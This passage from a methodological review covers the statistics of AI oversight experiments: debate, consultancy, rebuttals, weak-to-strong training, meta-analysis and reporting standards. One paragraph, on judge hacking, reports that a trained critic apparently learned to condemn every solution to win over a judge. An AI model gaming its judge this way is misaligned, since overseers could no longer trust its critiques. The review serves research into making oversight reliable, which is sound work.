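| Weak-to-strong training recovers part of the gap | Burns and colleagues; EleutherAI; Wen and colleagues | Burns and colleagues on chess with the smallest supervisors | Repeated |

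For assigned consultancy, the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues matters most because it had new authors, new debaters and two hidden-text tasks outside QuALITY. Fleming's repetition adds evidence that the original code gives similar results when someone else runs it. The ranking of debate above assigned consultancy does not extend to open consultancy, which beat open debate on the same hidden-text tasks.

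**Unaided judges.** Elasky and colleagues proposed the most likely condition, which is that the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does. Nobody has yet tested this on new pairings of critic and judge.

**Stronger debaters.** In most of the experiments where stronger debaters helped the judge, the judge couldn't see the text being debated, while in most of those where they didn't help, the judge could. Radhakrishnan's experiment is an exception, because its debaters argued about hidden stories and their skill still made little difference to a fixed judge. The "conditional" verdict is therefore close to "contradicted". Engels and colleagues also found that judges did about equally well against more and less capable debaters.

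**Rebuttals.** The strongest null result comes from Elasky and colleagues. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. On the 976 programming problems, this agreement limits the interval for the difference in accuracy to at most ±1.5 points, so rebuttals can have had little effect there. On the 120 puzzles, the interval could be as wide as ±4.4 points.

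In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, rebuttals raised the accuracy of the selected solutions on code and grid puzzles but lowered it on proofs in the formal language Lean. The gains on code and puzzles were larger than those from letting the solver think for longer, so extra text alone doesn't explain them. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues also found that a rebuttal helped a weakened judge, but their preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no advantage. Rebuttals may help only when the judge is weak, though Elasky and colleagues' weaker judges gained nothing from them.

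**Judge hacking.** The main opposing evidence is the Qwen experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*. They think the critic learned to condemn every solution because it gained nothing by being honest and spoke last. They suggest penalising critiques that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Nobody outside Kenton and colleagues' team appears to have repeated that team's success with short critiques. Arcadia Alignment's results are not a fully independent check on Wells and colleagues, because Jacob Pfau worked on both projects.

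Khan and colleagues found the same ranking with human and model judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges gained from debate, but the results for model judges ranged from clear gains to clear losses. When the prompt gave the model judge a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A researcher who had tested only one of these models could have predicted either that debate would help people or that it would not, depending on the model.

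**Weak-to-strong training.** The basic effect has the clearest replication record of the seven, because EleutherAI reproduced it on every dataset that could test it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that other researchers have adopted the same three-step procedure, which makes the results easier to compare. The replication record does not cover methods proposed for improving on ordinary training.

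### Why counting significant results misleads

The side with more studies in the table isn't necessarily right. Suppose four teams repeat the earlier worked example, in which a true lift of 5 points has a 52% chance of reaching significance. All four would reach significance only 7% of the time. The most likely outcome is two significant results and two nonsignificant ones. A reviewer would probably call that literature mixed and look for differences between the teams, even though the true effect was the same in every experiment.

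Counting significant results can become a less reliable way to detect a real effect as more small experiments are added. If each experiment has a 30% chance of detecting the effect, the chance that most of them are significant falls from 16% with five experiments to 5% with fifteen. A pooled estimate would become more precise with more experiments.

Counting also treats related experiments as separate votes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three experiments for the finding that debate beats assigned consultancy. All three used QuALITY, two share an author, and the third team adapted the second team's prompts. If the errors in three results correlate at 0.5, the results contain as much information as

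3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5

independent ones. The correlation here is unknown, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Unreported comparisons distort the count further. Elasky and colleagues list seven datasets that they abandoned, three because the answer labels were poor and four because their models already solved nearly everything. These are good reasons to drop a dataset, but the published comparisons come only from the datasets that remained. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. Extra tuning can give debate a real lead that would shrink if someone tuned the baseline as carefully.

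### What stands in the way of a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis would combine the sizes of the lifts instead of counting p-values. The usual model for experiments with different designs gives each lift the weight

1/(SE² + τ²),

where SE is the lift's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true lifts between experiments. The model needs a common scale, a common comparison, a standard error for each lift and enough experiments to estimate τ.

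Oversight researchers do not report results on a common scale. Most of the debate experiments use accuracy, Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, and in 2026 Kenton and colleagues measured both the judge's Matthews correlation and the trained model's accuracy. Converting between these metrics would require the full counts of right and wrong verdicts.

Even measures with the same name can differ. Kenton and colleagues measured their 45% for debate training from the baseline without a critic, whereas weak-to-strong researchers start from the weak supervisor's own accuracy. With the judge's own 66.7% as the starting point, the share recovered is

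(74.74 − 66.70)/(77.30 − 66.70) = 76%.

The model trained without a critic would have recovered 56%. Averaging the published 45% with weak-to-strong results would combine different quantities.

The weak-to-strong measure also has variants. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) calculates it from excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss. This gives the same answer as accuracy when the loss is the error rate, but usually not when the loss is squared error. For example, if the supervisor, student and ceiling models make typical errors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the student recovers half the gap in absolute error but 58% of the gap in squared error.

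Baselines vary just as much. Different experiments measure the improvement from debate against assigned consultancy, open consultancy, a bare solution or the judge's own earlier answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say the early debate experiments share one broad method, which is to compare judge accuracy in debate with judge accuracy in assigned consultancy. Those experiments are the best candidates for pooling, but even they lack some of the necessary numbers.

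For example, debate led assigned consultancy by about ten points in both experiments that compared them using human judges and each experiment's most skilled debaters. Pooling the two results gives an interval of roughly 4 to 16 points, but this requires assuming a correlation between verdicts by the same judge in one experiment and guessing how many verdicts each protocol received in the other. An analyst can't add the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues because they did not publish the exact accuracies. Two results also provide almost no information about τ, so the interval is better as a summary of these experiments than as a prediction of the next one.

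A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments from a neighbouring field, the study of people working with AI systems. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. This comparison requires each experiment to report scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and few oversight experiments report all three.

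## What reports of oversight experiments should contain

Oversight papers often leave out a number readers need to check a ranking of protocols, such as the interval for a lift or the accuracy of each training run. The table lists nine things a report should contain, each with an experiment whose conclusion it would have changed or clarified.

| What to report | Experiment | What it would have changed or clarified |
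|---|---|---|
| The population of questions, judges and pairings that the claim covers | Elasky and colleagues | The published intervals support claims about five pairings. For pairings in general, the average lift could be anywhere from −0.6 to 18.5 points. |
| The main comparison and its family of tests, chosen in advance | Carro and colleagues | The paper concludes that debate helps people and consultancy does not, without testing one against the other. |
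| The lift, paired where possible, with an interval that allows for clustering | Michael and colleagues | If verdicts by the same judge correlate at 0.07, debate's ten-point lead may not be significant. |
| An interval and a minimum detectable effect with every null result | The GSM8K repetition | With 100 problems, the experiment would usually have missed differences below 14 points. |
| At least two judge prompts, crossed with several pairings | Elasky and colleagues | A simpler prompt halved a 14-point lift. |
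| Open consultancy, and a judge who sees only the answer | Khan and colleagues | Debate beat a consultant with an assigned answer, but might not beat one that chooses its answer. |
| An audit of the answer key | Elasky and Nakasako | Faulty tests may explain part of the 90% of wrong programs that a judge accepted after debate. |
| Every training run, and how the researchers chose checkpoints | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Choosing and scoring each run's peak on the same data could account for much of debate's two-point lead. |
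| Transcripts, and the verdict on each question | Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | The paper plots accuracies without printing them, so nobody can pool its lifts with others. |

An abstract may need only a few words to name the population a result applies to, such as "on these five pairings". The wording matters because two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of similar questions, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

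### Checking the key and keeping the records

Checking a random sample of 60 questions is enough to rule out a badly flawed answer key. If the reviewer finds no errors, the key's true error rate is probably below 5%, because the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/60. A random sample can still miss errors that affect one protocol more than another. The reviewer should therefore also check questions on which the judge and the key disagree, with equal numbers drawn from each protocol, and without being told which protocol produced each verdict.

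For programming tasks, running a trusted solution through the tests catches some faults with little effort. In one BigCodeBench task that Elasky and colleagues describe, the tests rely on a constant that the test file never defines, so every program fails. Other faults can be found only by comparing the tests with the instructions. One test required three files to end up with the same name. The judge rightly accepted two programs that gave the files different names, and the answer key counted both verdicts as wrong.

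Abandoned runs need only a line each, giving the settings, the number of seeds and the result. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues mentioned that preliminary debates allowing a draw did no better than the baseline, but they gave no figures. They did describe step by step how they chose each run's peak.

Elasky and colleagues set a good example by releasing their prompts, settings and stored outputs for each round, along with scripts that rebuild the tables.

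### A results table for an invented study

Suppose researchers compare debate with open consultancy on programming problems. They use four model pairings, two judge prompts and a separate random sample of 500 problems for each pairing. Before starting, they choose the average lift across the two prompts as their main comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent and lifts in percentage points.

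| Pairing | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate | Lift with prompt A / B | Average lift (95% interval) | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 77.0 | 9.0 / 5.0 | 7.0 (3.1 to 10.9) | 0.002 |
| 2 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 5.0 (1.1 to 8.9) | 0.04 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 (−2.9 to 4.9) | 1.0 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 71.0 | −1.0 / −1.0 | −1.0 (−4.9 to 2.9) | 1.0 |
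| All four | 71.3 | 72.8 | 75.8 | 4.0 / 2.0 | 3.0 (−2.8 to 8.8) | Not in this family |

A note under the table would explain the two kinds of interval. The interval for a single pairing accounts for uncertainty from the choice of problems and treats the two prompts as fixed. The interval in the bottom row counts each pairing as one observation and uses the t distribution. The note would also give the minimum detectable effect for one pairing, 5.6 points, and the result of the key audit. If a reviewer found two errors in 60 problems, for example, the interval for the error rate would be about 1% to 11%.

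These results would support the claim that debate helped pairings 1 and 2, but they would not establish that debate helps weaker judges in general or that it makes no difference to pairings 3 and 4. An appendix should list how many correct and wrong solutions the judge accepted and rejected in each condition, so that other researchers can convert the results to other metrics.

### How to split a fixed budget

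The best design depends on how much each layer varies and what it costs. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the lift has a standard deviation of 50 points between questions, 7 between pairings and 5 between prompts. Suppose also that running one question under both protocols costs one unit of money, setting up each new pairing costs 200 units, and the researchers have 4,000 units to spend.

With *M* pairings and *n* different questions for each, the variance from pairings and questions is (7² + 50²/*n*)/*M*, and the cost is *M*(200 + *n*). For a fixed budget, the best *n* minimises the product

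(7² + 50²/*n*)(200 + *n*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*n* = √(200 × 50²/7²) ≈ 101.

The number of questions per pairing should be the square root of the product of the cost ratio and the variance ratio. About 100 questions per pairing would leave enough money for 13 pairings.

Prompts add another 5²/*V* to the variance, where *V* is the number of prompts that all pairings share. Researchers can divide each pairing's questions among several prompts, so adding a prompt takes little more than the time to write it.

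| Pairings | Questions per pairing | Judge prompts | Standard error of the average lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 1 | 8.6 points |
| 5 | 600 | 1 | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 600 | 4 | 4.1 points |
| 13 | 107 | 1 | 5.5 points |
| 13 | 107 | 4 | 3.4 points |
| 16 | 50 | 4 | 3.5 points |

With five pairings, going from one prompt to four lowers the standard error more than adding eight pairings and keeping one prompt. Cutting the number of questions from 107 to 50 hardly changes it. The calculation ignores interactions, such as a prompt that helps only one judge, and assumes that each pairing gets its own questions. If all 13 pairings shared the same 107 questions, and the pairings' lifts rose and fell together from question to question, the standard error could reach 5.8 points.

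The same reasoning applies to training seeds. Suppose models trained by the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and researchers compare one run of each method on 2,000 questions. The standard error is √(2 × 1.5² + 50²/2,000), or 2.4 points. Doubling the questions reduces it to 2.3 points, while doubling the runs reduces it to 1.9.

Researchers seldom know these variances beforehand, so Messing recommends a small pilot that varies every layer. In Messing's safety ratings, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On a multiple-choice test, repeating each question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the pilot's results to allocate the same budget.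 An oversight pilot would have to measure variation in the lift, not in scores. A pilot with only two or three prompts can show which layer matters most, but its variance estimates will be rough.

### The smallest gap worth reporting

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, also rank methods by small differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the standard tests for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. For each test, it calculates the smallest gap between two single-seed scores that a researcher should take seriously.

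Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and took the standard deviation *s* of the scores. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. Because *s* comes from only five runs, the multiplier for a 95% threshold is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives

2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*.

The threshold was 0.008 for one of the most reliable tests and 0.086, about a quarter of the average score, for one of the noisiest. Averaging several seeds lowers the threshold, but by less than Chanin states. Chanin's paper gives 1.6*s* for three seeds and 1.0*s* for five, but its own formula gives 2.3*s* and 1.5*s*.

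These thresholds account only for noise in scoring a finished autoencoder. To measure how much results vary between training runs, Chanin trained four similar variants with three seeds each. On nine of the 34 measures, a different variant won with each seed. If the variants were equally good, we would expect that on about 13. A gap can therefore exceed the threshold and still be due to a lucky training run.

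Consistent scores can also be wrong. On artificial data with known features, one test scored a perfect autoencoder lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Oversight researchers can look for similar problems by including a condition with a known outcome. In hidden-text experiments, for example, a judge who reads the whole text should do better than one who reads only the debate.

A team could produce such thresholds for oversight experiments by running debate and consultancy five times on the same questions, with new speeches each time, and publishing the standard deviation of the lift. A check that takes even less work would adapt the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in model behaviour. That test compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The oversight equivalent would compare two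 runs of the same protocol. If such runs often differ by as much as debate and consultancy do, the reported lift could be noise.

### Existing rules and whether they work

Conference checklists are the most widely adopted of the existing measures. As Du notes, they encourage authors to report seeds, settings and software and to release code, but do not specify how many runs are enough. The NeurIPS checklist also includes a question about error bars. An author can satisfy a checklist and still leave the ranking uncertain. For example, the 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS without intervals for its lifts.

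The evidence that checklists improve practice is limited. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* reports that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from about half to about three-quarters after the conference introduced a checklist and a code policy in 2019. Because both changes happened together, we can't credit the rise to the checklist alone. Papers that share code can also still report experiments that are too small.

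Preregistration means publicly recording the main comparison and analysis before collecting data. Machine-learning conferences do not generally require it, but there is some evidence from psychology that it helps. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. A likely reason for the gap is that registered reports have less selective reporting, although researchers may also choose them for riskier hypotheses. In oversight research, Recchia and colleagues planned their main comparison in advance.

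Government bodies have also started to publish guidance. NIST invited comments until March 2026 on a draft set of voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It was published by NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring beforehand, consider statistical power, inspect test questions and compare automated grades with human ones. It does not cover interpreting results or studying how much AI helps people, so it offers little help with human-judge experiments. NAAIMES also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That code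 applies to companies that develop models, not to researchers publishing papers.

Statistical advice is now easier to follow. Miller recommends reporting paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between scores. Software such as *evalci* handles pairing, clustering and multiple comparisons with decades-old methods. Some authors already go further. Le and colleagues marked their smallest detectable difference on their results chart, so readers could see that it exceeded the spread among all six versions of their model. They also widened an interval to 99% to allow for five comparisons.

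Such examples show that researchers can follow the advice with reasonable effort, but not that following it makes rankings more reliable. Testing that would require comparing how often results replicate in papers that follow the advice and in papers that don't, and oversight research has too few replications for such a comparison. The general guidance doesn't cover the choice between assigned and open consultancy, so oversight researchers would have to add that rule themselves.

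### Exploration, cost and outdated models

Researchers can choose a main comparison in advance and still explore freely if they keep some questions for a final test. If Elasky and colleagues had used 300 of their 976 programming problems to read transcripts and rewrite prompts, the standard error on the other 676 would have been about 2.3 points instead of 1.9. That increase is small compared with the lift of 14 points. In an appendix, they describe their families of tests as exploratory, but in the abstract they call the gains statistically significant without that qualification. NAAIMES also lets evaluators adjust prompts and scoring between runs if they record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

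Cost is a stronger objection to repeat runs in training experiments, but making those runs shorter can reduce it. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy had peaked or levelled off about 40% of the way through training. Five runs that stopped there would use about as much compute as two full ones. They would show how much peak accuracy varies between seeds, but not whether it lasts. Training on a fifth of the data also made accuracy and reward change faster, though the models did worse on new problems. A team that can afford only one run can still publish it as evidence about one trained model. With three runs, it should report all three results and avoid the sign-flip test, which cannot reach significance with so few runs.

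The last objection is that companies replace models before anyone can repeat an experiment. Inference-only experiments can be quick to repeat. Fleming's repetition took about four hours and $60. Researchers can also include a pairing of open-weight models, which others can keep running after a company withdraws its hosted ones. If an experiment requires hosted models, a new judge can at least read the old debates from stored transcripts.

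Repeating an experiment with newer models tests whether a protocol keeps working as models improve, though it is not a direct replication. For example, most of the 14-point lift that Elasky and colleagues found disappeared with a stronger judge. A developer choosing a protocol for next year's models would need to know about that drop, even if the original measurement was accurate.
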